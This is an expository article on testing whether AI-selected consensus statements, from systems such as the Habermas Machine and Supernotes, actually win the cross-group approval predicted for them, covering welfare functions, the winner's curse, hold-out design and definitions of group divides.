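# Testing whether AI-selected consensus statements win the cross-group approval predicted for them

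## What do these systems predict, and why must people check the prediction?

Consensus search uses AI to write a text that people who disagree can accept. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, writes many versions of a statement. A second model estimates how each person would rate each version, and the system returns the version with the best predicted approval across the group. Researchers have applied the method to political questions put to small groups, to summaries of public opinion, and to the notes that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts.

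These systems appeal mostly because they save time and money. Citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group of residents discusses a public question, are slow and expensive, and a human mediator can try only a few drafts on a group before its members lose patience. A program can write a hundred drafts and show people only one, because it uses predicted ratings in place of real ones. The value of the final text therefore depends on whether those predictions are accurate.

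### The four steps

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which three participants in the UK each wrote a short opinion on whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One thought the higher limits were fine but wanted the limits in built-up areas reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits for cleaner air, lower fuel use and fewer deaths. The third was mostly content with the existing limits and approved of the reductions around schools and parks. These three are contributors, meaning people whose written opinions go into the system that produces the statement.

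1. **Generate.** A language model takes the question and the three opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
2. **Predict.** An approval predictor takes the question, one contributor's opinion and one candidate, and returns a score for how far that person would agree. Three people and 16 candidates make 48 scores.
3. **Combine.** A welfare function, which is a rule for turning individual ratings into one group score, reduces the 48 scores to 16.
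4. **Select.** The candidate with the highest group score becomes the output.

The resulting statement says that current speed limits are appropriate, calls for stricter enforcement where there are many pedestrians, and adds that people need to learn more about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. It includes something from every participant, but it opens by rejecting what the second participant asked for. The predictor's score is a guess at whether that person would endorse the statement, which can't be determined by rereading it.

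Bakker and colleagues trained their predictor on earlier ratings. They had participants rate six candidate statements on a seven-point agreement scale, split each set into pairs, and dropped the ties. They then trained the predictor to pick the statement in each pair that the person had rated higher, given the question and that person's own opinion. After training, the predictor can rank new statements for a new person from a single paragraph of that person's opinion. Other systems skip this training and ask a general-purpose language model how a particular person would rate a statement. A model used this way is a simulated rater.

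### Turning many ratings into one score

Two people may love a statement that a third detests. Whether it should beat a statement that all three find merely acceptable depends on the welfare function. Bakker and colleagues take theirs from welfare economics, a family of rules with one adjustable number, α, that sets how much weight inequality between people carries:

$$W_\alpha=\Big[\big(u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\cdots+u_n^{1-\alpha}\big)/n\Big]^{1/(1-\alpha)}\quad(\alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\ne 1);\qquad W_1=(u_1u_2\cdots u_n)^{1/n}$$

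Here $u_i$ is the predicted rating of person $i$ and $n$ is the number of people. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary mean, which economists call utilitarian welfare. At α = 1 it gives the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, which falls quickly when any one rating is low. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the lowest rating in the group. This last rule is named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging social arrangements by the position of the worst-off. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) uses the parameter p = 1 − α for the same family, so p = 1 gives the mean and the score approaches the minimum as p goes to minus infinity.

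Two invented statements, each with ratings from three people on a scale of 1 to 7, show how much the choice matters:

| | Ratings | Mean (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | Minimum (α → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 7, 7, 2 | 5.33 | 4.61 | 2 |
| Statement B | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5 |

Statement A has the highest mean, but statement B has the highest geometric mean and the highest minimum. The winner changes at an α of about one half. "The statement with the highest predicted approval" is therefore undefined until someone chooses a rule for combining the predictions, and two systems with identical predictors can return different statements if they use different rules.

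All of these rules assume that one person's 5 means the same as another's. Bakker and colleagues state this assumption, but their training method gives some reason to worry about it. A predictor trained only on pairs of ratings from the same person learns which statement that person prefers, but not how that person's scores compare with anyone else's. If its scores for one contributor were all a point too high, the ranking by the mean would not change, because every candidate would gain equally, but the ranking by the minimum could, because a different person might appear to be the least satisfied.

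### Four systems

Most of the evidence on consensus search comes from four systems, three of which return a single statement.

The speed-limit example uses the consensus writer that Bakker and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind. It takes the opinions of up to five people and returns one statement. In the main experiments, it selects the statement with the highest mean predicted approval.

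Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe its successor, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The system replaces the welfare function with a simulated election, lets the group criticise the winning draft, writes a revision, and again returns one statement.

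*Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for Community Notes, the scheme in which users of X write and rate notes on misleading posts. A language model writes 100 candidate notes for a post, and a predictor estimates how a sampled jury of raters would judge each one. Based on these estimates, the system returns the note that does best on Community Notes' own bridging score, which is high only when raters who usually disagree both approve. The paper appeared at the ACM Web Conference in April 2025.

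The system in *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) returns a slate of several statements. In a trial on abortion policy with 100 participants, the slate had five statements, each meant for a fifth of the participants.

The procedure of Fish and colleagues selects a slate of five statements. It looks for a statement that a fifth of the participants would all rate highly, sets those people aside, and repeats the search among the rest. Participants don't have to like the other four statements. A high rating for one's own statement is therefore evidence of good representation, but it doesn't show whether opposing camps agree.

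The Habermas Machine's simulated election also includes real votes at a late stage. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes two levels of selection. First, the system samples 16 statements, predicts how each group member would rank them, and keeps the winner. It repeats this to produce four finalists, which the actual members then rank. Both levels use the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs and, when the results form a cycle, uses the strength of the victories to pick a winner. The members therefore choose among four statements that the system selected using predicted rankings. In *Habermolt* (2026), a newer system that also returns one statement, AI agents standing in for the users both write the candidate statements and rank them.

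Because the Schulze method uses only the order of preferences, it does not need one person's 5 to equal another's. The drawback is that it follows majorities. In the table above, two people out of three prefer A to B, so A wins however much the third dislikes it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences, combines them with a voting rule and, unlike bridging systems, gives no special credit for approval from opposed camps.

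Chooi and colleagues object that nobody has properly defined what it would take for a voting rule to find common ground. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule under which near-identical candidates do not split the vote, and Chooi and colleagues show how this property can lead to a bad result. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. A system can therefore forecast every vote correctly and still return a text that a large minority rejects. Chooi and colleagues propose giving minorities a veto in proportion to their size, so that 30% of the group could block a statement if they all ranked the same 70% of the alternatives above it.

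### Three claims that need separate tests

Reports on these systems tend to treat three different claims as one: that the predictor is accurate, that people like the chosen statement, and that people on both sides like it more than the alternative. Any of these claims can be true while another is false.

Testing accuracy means comparing predicted ratings with the ratings people actually gave to statements not used in training. Fish and colleagues did this with participants who had each rated five example statements. They hid one of the five ratings and asked a language model to predict it from the person's survey answers and the other four ratings. They measured accuracy separately, after proving what the procedure guarantees if every prediction is perfect and before testing the finished slate on a new sample of people. De and colleagues also tested their predictor on past Community Notes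 ratings, separately from their survey of human readers.

A predictor that is accurate on ordinary statements may still be inaccurate on the winner, because selection favours candidates that the predictor overrates. Suppose 16 candidates would all earn the same group score, and the predictions miss it by independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest prediction will be too high by about 0.9 points on average. With 100 candidates, the excess grows to about 1.25 points. Real candidates differ in merit and real errors are less regular, but the bias is generally upward, and searching more candidates increases it. The selected statement's predicted score is therefore especially risky to accept without asking people.

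Finding out whether people like the statement requires asking raters who have read it, and the wording of the question matters. Tessler and colleagues asked participants how strongly they endorsed a statement and, separately, how good its argument was regardless of their own opinion. Consensus search is designed to maximise endorsement, meaning a rater's own agreement. But endorsement is easy to win. A statement that roads should be safe for everyone would probably please all three contributors to the speed-limit question without bringing them any closer to an answer.

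A selected statement can win high endorsement even if the predictor is poor, because if all 16 candidates are good, one picked at random would also do well. To find out whether the prediction step helps, researchers run an ablation, which compares the full system with a version that lacks one component, in this case the selection by predicted approval.

The claim about both sides requires the most evidence. Researchers need an alternative text for the same people to judge, preferably one written by a person, such as a mediator's draft or an existing fact-checking note. They also need to sort the raters into sides and get a result for each side. They usually report the outcome as a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which one kind of text comes out ahead, but an overall win rate can hide low approval on one side. Statement A beats statement B on the mean and in a straight vote, but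 the person who gave A a 2 might be the only member of the group from the other side.

Researchers can easily skip tests with people because the system already produces a number that looks like a finding. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, build a statement word by word, searching for the text that best suits the least satisfied participant. They give a language model each participant's opinion and use the probability it assigns to the statement as a measure of how much that participant would agree. They then judge the finished statements by the same measure, computed with the same model. A better score therefore shows only that the search is good at finding statements that do well on this measure. Blair and Larson did compare the measure with ratings from 42 people, who had each rated five statements about abortion,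 but the search had not produced those statements.

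## What has to be held out for a test to count?

Holding something out means keeping it from the system until the test. In consensus search, researchers can hold out a rating, a question, a whole topic, everything after a certain date, a person's opinion, or the person altogether. The word "unseen" covers all of these, but each supports a different claim. Whatever researchers hold out, they can't test the winning statement with the same score the system used to pick it.

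### Why the winner's predicted score is too high

Suppose a model writes 16 candidate statements, and exactly 60% of people would approve of each one. The approval predictor's errors are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so about eleven of the 16 predictions will fall between 55% and 65%. The system picks the statement with the highest prediction. Since all 16 have the same true approval rate, that statement is the one whose prediction has the largest upward error.

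The largest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, a value that Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use in their analysis of the same problem. The expected score of the winner is therefore

$$60\%+1.77\times 5\%\approx 69\%$$

The system predicts 69% approval for the statement it selects, but actual approval is 60%. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option falls short of its estimate on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give 32 as an example of how many candidates the Habermas Machine might generate. With that many, the expected best score rises to about 70%, and with 100 it passes 72%, while true approval stays at 60%.

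Real candidates differ in merit, which shrinks the overstatement. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the general formula:

$$\text{expected overstatement}=m_N\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}$$

Here $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, $V$ is the variance of the prediction error, and λ is the reliability, the share of the variation in predicted scores that comes from true differences between candidates. If true approval in the example also had a standard deviation of 5 points, λ would be one half. The winner's predicted approval would then average about 72% and its true approval about 66%. The predicted score would be six points too high, but the winner would still be six points better than a typical candidate, so an inflated score doesn't prove that the predictor is useless.

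The errors are also unlikely to be independent. All 16 candidates come from one model working on the same opinions, and if the predictor misunderstands one contributor, it may misjudge every candidate in the same direction. An error common to all the candidates can't affect which one wins, so if half the error variance in the first example were common, the expected overstatement would fall from 8.8 points to 6.2. But the common error stays in the winner's score, and writing more candidates doesn't remove it.

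Hu and Tang measured the effect in a different setting, where language models rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best on a small set of tasks. When the models reused the same 16 tasks for selection, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out tasks by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points when they used 256 tasks. This process involved many rounds of selection, so scores had more chances to be inflated by luck than in one round of consensus search. But De and colleagues also selected more than once, using their predictor first to choose the prompt for writing notes and then to choose among the notes.

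Their survey shows the expected gap between predicted and actual scores. It included only posts whose winning note had a predicted bridging score above 0.4, the threshold for helpful status, but those notes averaged 0.32 when people rated them. Selection probably explains some of the drop, but nobody can say how much, because the survey participants were also different people from the Community Notes users whose ratings the predictor was trained on.

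The remedy is to have people rate the statement after it has been selected. Those ratings played no part in the choice, so luck in the choice can't inflate them, though they can still be imprecise. If 100 randomly chosen people say yes or no to a statement, the standard error of the approval rate is about 5 percentage points. Even ratings from people can be biased if they were also used to make the selection. Members of a group using the Habermas Machine rank four finalists, and the winner's ratings from that vote would have a milder version of the bias. Tessler and colleagues later asked the members to choose between the first winner and the revised one, which is a fresh judgement of both.

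### Ratings, questions and topics

The smallest thing to hold out is a single rating. Fish and colleagues did this in their hidden-rating test, which checked 500 predictions. Success on this test shows that the predictor can fill in a missing rating for a person it has plenty of other data about, on a subject that person has already discussed at length. It doesn't show how accurate the predictor would be for someone who has rated nothing, or for a statement that won because the predictor predicted high approval for it.

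A careless split of ratings can also leak test answers into training. In the training data of Bakker and colleagues, one person's six ratings make up to 15 pairs, and each statement appears in up to five of them. If the predictor were trained on pairs showing that this person preferred A to B and B to C, predicting the choice between A and C would be easy. When they tuned the predictor, Bakker and colleagues avoided this by splitting the data by question, which kept all the pairs from one question on the same side.

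For the final evaluation, the researchers set aside questions they had never given the system. A language model had written 3,500 debate questions from 152 handwritten examples, and the researchers removed those that were nonsensical, too technical or likely to provoke extremist views. They grouped the remaining 2,922 by meaning into 110 topics (125 according to an appendix) and used 2,320 of the questions for training. Of the rest, 300 came from the same topics as the training questions and 302 came from 14 topics left out of training entirely.

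Good results on the 300 held-out questions show that the system did more than memorise its training questions. They don't show much else, because some questions are closely related. One topic contains 25 questions about food taxes, including whether there should be a tax on junk food and whether to remove all tax on food and groceries. Much of what people write about one of these would also apply to the other.

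The 302 questions remove that help, and participants preferred the system's statements over the alternatives about as often as on familiar topics. But the new topics were fairly ordinary. They came from the same 152 examples, concerned the same country, and had passed the same filter. The researchers tried 1,000 random splits and kept the one in which the held-out topics were about as varied as the others. The questions also divided people less. Groups had members on both sides in 37.1% of rounds, compared with 50.6% for familiar topics, though part of that difference may be because the groups had four members instead of five. The test supports using the system on similar British policy questions, but it offers little evidence about a planning dispute in one town or politics in another country.

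### Later time periods

A system in use has to predict ratings that don't exist yet. To imitate this, De and colleagues sorted 2.1 million Community Notes ratings by date. They trained the predictor on the earliest 80%, tuned it on the next 10% and tested it on the last 10%. If a note had ratings on both sides of a boundary, they removed it from the later period. Otherwise the predictor could have scored well by learning how people received a note and then predicting more ratings of the same note.

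The predictor also needs information about the rater. This comes partly from the rater factor, a number calculated from past ratings that places a person on the main axis of disagreement. De and colleagues calculated it from the ratings available up to the end of the relevant period. Taken literally, this excludes ratings from later periods but includes the rating being predicted, which would then help determine the rater factor used to predict it. One more rating would hardly matter for someone with hundreds, but it might for a newcomer. A stricter test would use only ratings made before the one being predicted.

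A split by date can show whether a predictor keeps working as the news changes. It doesn't hold out the raters, since the same users can appear before and after the split date. In this case it doesn't test AI-written notes either, because all the ratings were of notes from the platform's past.

In their survey, De and colleagues also used only the notes and ratings that existed for each post one hour after its third note appeared, and they compared the AI's note with the best existing note at that moment. The system therefore could not use later ratings, which it would not have in real use.

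### The scoring model

When researchers can't get human ratings, they often ask a language model to judge the finished statements. If the same model also selected the statements, its errors affect both the selection and the judging. Fish and colleagues had this problem because the 100 people who supplied opinions never saw the statements written from them. In one check, they formed random groups of four and compared AI statements with the members' own statements by the lowest rating each was predicted to get in the group. One AI statement picked at random beat all four human ones 61.1% of the time. The best of four AI statements did so 79.0% of the time, but the same predictor chose that statement and judged whether it won. Some of the improvement may be real, and some may be luck of the kind in the 69% example.

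A separate judge helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's. In the 16-candidate example, a second model with unrelated errors would score the winner at 60% on average, which is correct. If the two models' errors were equally large and had a correlation of 0.8, the second model would score the winner at about 67% on average, and the researchers might mistake this for independent confirmation.

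Adding judges doesn't solve the problem if they share their biases. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. *Habermolt* uses two AI judges that come from different companies and wrote none of the statements. It counts a verdict only if the judge reaches the same one when the two statements are shown in the opposite order. These precautions deal with judges scoring their own statements and favoring whichever text comes first, but only asking people can show whether they would agree with the judges.

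### Contributors and the public

Researchers can also withhold a person's opinion from the system and still ask that person to rate the result. Bakker and colleagues left out one or two opinions from a group of five without telling the participants. The excluded members agreed with the statements somewhat less than the others did, so the system must have been using what particular people wrote.

Tessler and colleagues used the same idea for critiques. In 50 groups with 245 participants, everyone criticised a draft and then ranked new statements, some from a version of the system that was given the critiques and some from a version that wasn't. The groups ranked the statements written with the critiques higher. Since everyone had made the same effort, wanting to see that effort rewarded can't explain the preference.

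The excluded members in these experiments still don't represent the public. They had just spent several minutes writing about the question, and the statement drew on the views of the others in their group.

Holding out raters from training is a different precaution. Bakker and colleagues recruited new participants for every session, with 1,524 people in the training sessions and 1,687 others in the evaluations, so the system couldn't have learned the evaluators' individual tastes in advance. But this wasn't a test on the public, because the evaluators had normally helped to shape the statements they judged. Each evaluator first wrote an opinion, which the system normally used to write candidate statements before choosing the one it predicted that person and the rest of the group would like.

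Two quantities are therefore in play. Let $C$ be a group of $n$ contributors, $s_C$ the statement that the system produces from their opinions, and $a_i(s)$ the approval that person $i$ gives to statement $s$:

$$\text{contributor approval}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in C}a_i(s_C)\qquad\qquad \text{population approval}=\mathbb{E}_{j\notin C}\big[a_j(s_C)\big]$$

The second expression is the average over people $j$ from the wider population who had no part in the process. The two can differ widely even if the contributors are a perfectly random sample. Suppose a town is evenly divided on a question, and a crude system adopts whatever view most of its group holds. In a random group of five, at least four people will be on the same side 37.5% of the time. Over many such groups, the system would please an average of more than two thirds of its contributors but only half of the town. Recruiting new people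 for each session doesn't close this gap, because the system fits a new statement to each new group. Running more sessions only makes the estimate of contributor approval more precise.

Taking part may also change how people rate statements. Tessler and colleagues point out that participants may endorse a statement because they see it as the outcome of a fair process, even if it doesn't fully match their own view. Someone who only reads the statement in a newspaper doesn't have that reason to endorse it.

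Which quantity matters depends on the use. Five committee members who want a text they can all sign need contributor approval, but a government that wants to publish the text as something the country could accept needs population approval.

Contributors' approval doesn't establish that outsiders would approve, even when the contributors are a representative sample. Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region, but these people also wrote the opinions the system worked from, so the study measured approval among contributors. The researchers also had 155 people who hadn't contributed judge statements from an earlier experiment, but asked them to rate qualities such as clarity and fairness, not whether they endorsed the statements themselves.

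Fish and colleagues measured population approval. They produced their slate from the opinions of 100 US residents, then had a new sample of 100, balanced by gender and by vote in the 2020 presidential election, rate the statements. The contributors never rated the slate, so the study did not measure contributor approval, which is the only kind Bakker and colleagues measured in their experiments.

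The test still included one selection step, because the researchers assigned 20 of the new participants to each of the five statements in whatever way gave the highest average rating, and reported the ratings from those assignments. They did the same for the comparison slate, but these ratings can't show how popular any one statement is.

New raters can represent only the population they come from. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that the Habermas Machine was trained on data from 2,110 people on a UK crowdsourcing site, too few of them over 65. They add that a predictor trained on a narrow group may be less accurate for everyone else. Testing with more volunteers from the same site probably wouldn't reveal that weakness.

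The table lists the least that researchers must hold out to support each claim.

| Claim | Minimum hold-out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor can fill in a known person's missing rating | That rating, and any comparison that gives it away | Fish and colleagues: one rating in five |
| The system works on new questions | Every opinion and rating on those questions | Bakker and colleagues: 300 questions |
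| The system works on new topics | Every question on those topics | Bakker and colleagues: 302 questions |
| The predictor will keep working | All later data, including ratings used to calculate rater factors | De and colleagues, apart from the rater factors |
| The statement reflects what particular people wrote | Some members' opinions, with those members still rating | Bakker and colleagues: one or two opinions left out |
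| An AI judge prefers one method to another | The judging model, kept out of writing and selection | *Habermolt*: two outside judges |
| Contributors approve of the winner | Their ratings, kept out of training and selection | Bakker and colleagues: new participants each session |
| The public approves of the winner | People from that public who had no part in training, writing or selection | Fish and colleagues: a second sample of 100, for a slate |

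## How is a divide between groups defined, and can the definition change the verdict?

Fresh raters can show how many people approve of a statement, but researchers must also decide who belongs to which side before they can show that opposing sides approve of it. They have defined this divide by people's answers to a yes/no question, by party, by nationality and by patterns in past votes, and the choice of definition can change which statement wins.

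Suppose 70% of the raters are on the left and 30% are on the right. Statement A has the approval of 90% of the left and 50% of the right, and statement B has the approval of 72% and 70%. Counting everyone together gives

$$A:\ 0.7\times 90+0.3\times 50=78\%\qquad\qquad B:\ 0.7\times 72+0.3\times 70=71.4\%$$

so A wins. If the score is the approval of the less satisfied side, B wins by 70% to 50%.

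If the same people are grouped by month of birth instead, every group is about 70% left, so A gets about 78% approval in each group and B about 71%. A now wins on the group minimum too, and a researcher could truthfully report that it had strong approval in all twelve groups, even though half of the right still rejects it.

### Disagreement inside a small group

To measure disagreement, Bakker and colleagues turned each debate question into a claim beginning "We should", which they called a position statement. Participants rated their agreement with it before they wrote an opinion or saw any candidate statement. A round contained disagreement if the group had members on both sides. Because the ratings come first, nobody can adjust the sides afterwards to suit the result.

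By this measure, about half of the rounds on familiar topics contained no disagreement. Tessler and colleagues found some disagreement in 77% of Habermas Machine rounds, so theirs is the harder test. When everyone in a group gives the same answer, a statement that repeats it can please them all. For this reason, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) excludes groups without initial disagreement from its analysis of opinion change.

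These rates also depend on group size. If every question split the population 87 to 13, about half of random groups of five would contain both views, but only 43% of groups of four would. When Bakker and colleagues moved to new topics and smaller groups, disagreement fell, and the change in group size could explain a little over half of that drop. A rate of 77% in groups of five would correspond to a split of about 75 to 25.

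Many of the groups that count as divided are also barely divided. With an 87–13 split, about three quarters of the divided groups of five would have a single dissenter. A statement could satisfy the other four members and still fail with the only person it needed to win over. The scarcity of disagreement may also help explain why Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in average or minimum ratings when they changed the welfare function, since a rule that protects the least satisfied member makes little difference in a group that agrees.

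A yes/no question also groups together people who want different things. One person may want lower speed limits to prevent deaths, and another to discourage driving. They would count as agreeing, but a statement about making car journeys safer might please only the first.

Researchers can instead compare the majority with the minority in each discussion, as Tessler and colleagues did. This helps show whether a system just adopts the majority's view. But the side in the majority can change from one group to the next. In a country split 60–40, the smaller side would be the majority in about 32% of random groups of five. If the country were evenly split, a system that always favoured the left would look neutral, because the left would be in the minority as often as in the majority.

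### Parties and nations

Political labels stay the same from group to group. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, used them to check the system that later became Community Notes. They asked Twitter users outside the programme whether particular notes were helpful, and let them report their party. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes chosen by the algorithm helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. The overall figure, 64% in the last survey wave, does not show that gap.

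Compared with notes chosen in other ways, however, the algorithm's notes had an advantage in an earlier wave of about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. Both parties therefore preferred the algorithm's choices, even though one party liked them much more than the other. The researchers used the same wave to choose among algorithms, so the advantage may be somewhat inflated.

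Party labels leave out people who support no party, don't carry over to other countries, and are a poor fit for the many disputes that don't follow party lines.

In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) worked with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024. They used three fixed groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They decided against two groups because they thought this could have marginalised Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either side.

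Participants wrote short responses to questions and voted on a sample of one another's. Software estimated the missing votes. The organisers then picked responses whose estimated approval passed a threshold in all the groups, and added others that did well under the Community Notes model. A language model condensed these into a few statements, and reviewers from the different sides checked the statements. Finally, the participants voted on every statement, and the organisers used no estimated votes.

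About 120 people took part in the joint phase. Agreement in the group that agreed least ranged from 90% to 94% across five demands to world leaders, and from 84% to 96% across five messages to residents of the region. The 84% was for a call to end the occupation and settlement expansion, and the 96% was for recognising both peoples' right to self-determination. Konya and colleagues withheld each group's figures because they feared that someone might use them to stir up division, so readers cannot tell which group agreed least with each statement.

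These are the clearest results for opposing groups that researchers defined before the vote. They don't show that the Israeli or Palestinian public would agree, because the participants were self-selected peacebuilders who also supplied the responses the statements were based on. No one voted on an alternative set of statements written without AI, so the study can't show how much the method contributed.

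Adding more groups isn't always safer. Suppose a statement has 80% approval in every group and researchers ask 20 people from each. By chance alone, the lowest group result would average about 72% with three groups and about 66% with ten. Konya and colleagues worried that if they also divided people by age, gender and religiosity, one wrong estimate for a subgroup could eliminate a statement that bridged the main conflict. They therefore added responses chosen with the Community Notes model.

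### Opinion clusters

In Polis, an online discussion tool, people submit short statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups those who vote alike. The organisers don't need to know anyone's party or nationality, and they may discover a division they hadn't expected.

With two clusters, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of each that agree with a statement. Polis multiplies them. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* uses the smaller of the two as its bridging score and finds that the two scores track each other closely in practice. They can still rank statements differently. A statement with 95% and 60% approval beats one with 70% and 70% on the product (0.57 to 0.49) but loses on the minimum (0.60 to 0.70). A third formula, $p_Ap_B+(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$, measures shared opinion rather than shared approval, so a statement that 95% of both clusters reject would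 score about 0.9.

Konya and colleagues warn that people agree more easily on bland or abstract statements, which could bias any of these scores towards empty text. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* tested a related worry, that ambiguous statements bridge best because each side can read them its own way. It found no significant link between ambiguity and the bridging score in four Polis datasets. This somewhat eases the worry about ambiguity, but the scores could still favour statements that are clear but empty.

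Clustering also imposes a sharp border on opinions that may vary smoothly. Two people close to the border but on opposite sides of it may agree about nearly everything. If people near the border cast most of the votes for a statement, it can appear to have support in both clusters even though people further from the border dislike it.

### The Community Notes model

Community Notes places everyone on a continuous line based only on their past ratings, so it needs no border between groups. Meta runs a similar scheme on its own platforms and also uses only rating history to identify people who usually disagree. Its *Community Notes* guide sets a minimum of ten ratings before a contributor's ratings count.

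The model in Wojcik and colleagues predicts the rating that user $u$ will give to note $n$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

The overall mean level, $\mu$, reflects how readily people rate notes helpful in general. The rater intercept, $i_u$, is higher for lenient raters. The rater factor, $f_u$, is the rater's position on the main axis of disagreement, and the note factor, $f_n$, measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of that axis. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The note intercept, $i_n$, is the bridging score, which measures how helpful people find the note beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain.

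Nobody enters the positions by hand. The software finds the values that minimise

$$\sum_{u,n}(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2+\lambda_i\Big(\mu^2+\sum_u i_u^2+\sum_n i_n^2\Big)+\lambda_f\Big(\sum_u f_u^2+\sum_n f_n^2\Big)$$

The first sum covers the ratings people gave, and the other terms are penalties that keep the estimates small unless the ratings justify larger ones. Wojcik and colleagues set $\lambda_i$ at 0.15 and $\lambda_f$ at 0.03, so the penalty on an intercept is five times the penalty on a factor of the same size.

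For each note, the model in effect draws a straight line through the ratings, with the raters' positions on the horizontal axis. The slope is the note factor. The note intercept is the line's height at zero minus the ordinary level of ratings. The score therefore estimates how someone in the middle of the axis would rate the note.

This reduces the advantage of the larger side. If the left sits at −1 and the right at +1, the height at zero is the plain average of the two sides' approval, regardless of how many people are on each side. Statement A from the opening example gets 70% and B gets 71%, so B narrowly wins.

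The unequal penalties matter when all the raters come from one side, because their ratings can't show whether the note is helpful to everyone or only appeals to people like them. The fit assigns most of the approval to the factor, which has the smaller penalty. The table shows the result for three notes, each with ten raters who all rate it helpful, assuming that the ordinary rating is 0.5 and the raters' own values stay fixed.

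| Positions of the ten raters | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Five at −1, five at +1 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| All ten at +1 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| One at −1, nine at +1 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

In the 2022 system, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to earn helpful status, so the one-sided note fails. With an ordinary rating of 0.5, the two sides must average at least 0.9 to meet that threshold, so neither side's approval can be below 80%. But the last row shows that a single rater can stand in for an entire side. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists further conditions in X's current system, including a limit on the note factor, minimum numbers of net helpful ratings and filters on raters.

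The penalty also pulls a note's intercept closer to zero when the note has few ratings. The penalty for a given intercept is fixed, but the squared errors add up with every rating, so the penalty matters less as ratings accumulate. In the simplified example, a note with $n$ raters balanced between the two sides keeps a share $n/(n+0.15)$ of the intercept it would have without a penalty, which is 97% with five ratings and more than 99% with 50. A larger problem for notes with few ratings is that the first few raters may all come from one side, as in the second row of the table. The penalty also pulls raters towards zero when they have rated few notes, so a committed partisan with a short history can look neutral.

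The result also depends on where zero is placed. If the left is at −0.5 instead of −1, it is closer to zero and has more influence on the height of the line there. Statement A then gets 76.7% and B gets 71.3%, even though people's opinions of both statements are unchanged.

| Rule | Statement A | Statement B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean | 78% | 71.4% | A |
| Lower of left and right | 50% | 70% | B |
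| Product of left and right | 45% | 50.4% | B |
| Height at zero, left at −1 and right at +1 | 70% | 71% | B |
| Height at zero, left at −0.5 and right at +1 | 76.7% | 71.3% | A |

### When the same axis selects and judges

De and colleagues placed their survey participants on the same kind of axis they had used to select the notes. Even with new ratings, such a test can't show whether the axis captures the disagreement that matters, because it leaves out any divide that the selection left out.

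The note intercept behaves much like an ordinary mean along a divide that the axis leaves out. Suppose 90% of raters trust public health agencies and 10% don't, in equal proportions on the left and the right. If 97% of the first group and 40% of the second approve of a note about vaccines, approval is 91.3% on both the left and the right. That is enough for helpful status if the ordinary rating is 0.5. The score doesn't show that most of the people who distrust the agencies rejected the note.

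The first check for this problem is to compare the axis with information from outside the ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, inferred the politics of accounts in 13 countries from the politicians they followed and from an expert survey of parties. In the US, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. The axis captures the American party divide, although the model had no party labels.

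Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the divide underlying bridging scores follows each country's main political division fairly closely, but in Japan and Brazil that division also reflects attitudes to elites and institutions. The same bridging score, such as 0.40, can therefore represent agreement across different divides in different countries.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one axis is enough. They refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and interpreted the first axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions. To check that the second axis was real, they compared how well models with different numbers of axes predicted held-out ratings in a somewhat later dataset. Adding the first axis to a model with only intercepts cut the typical error from 0.377 to 0.309. Adding a second cut it to 0.290, and a third made almost no difference.

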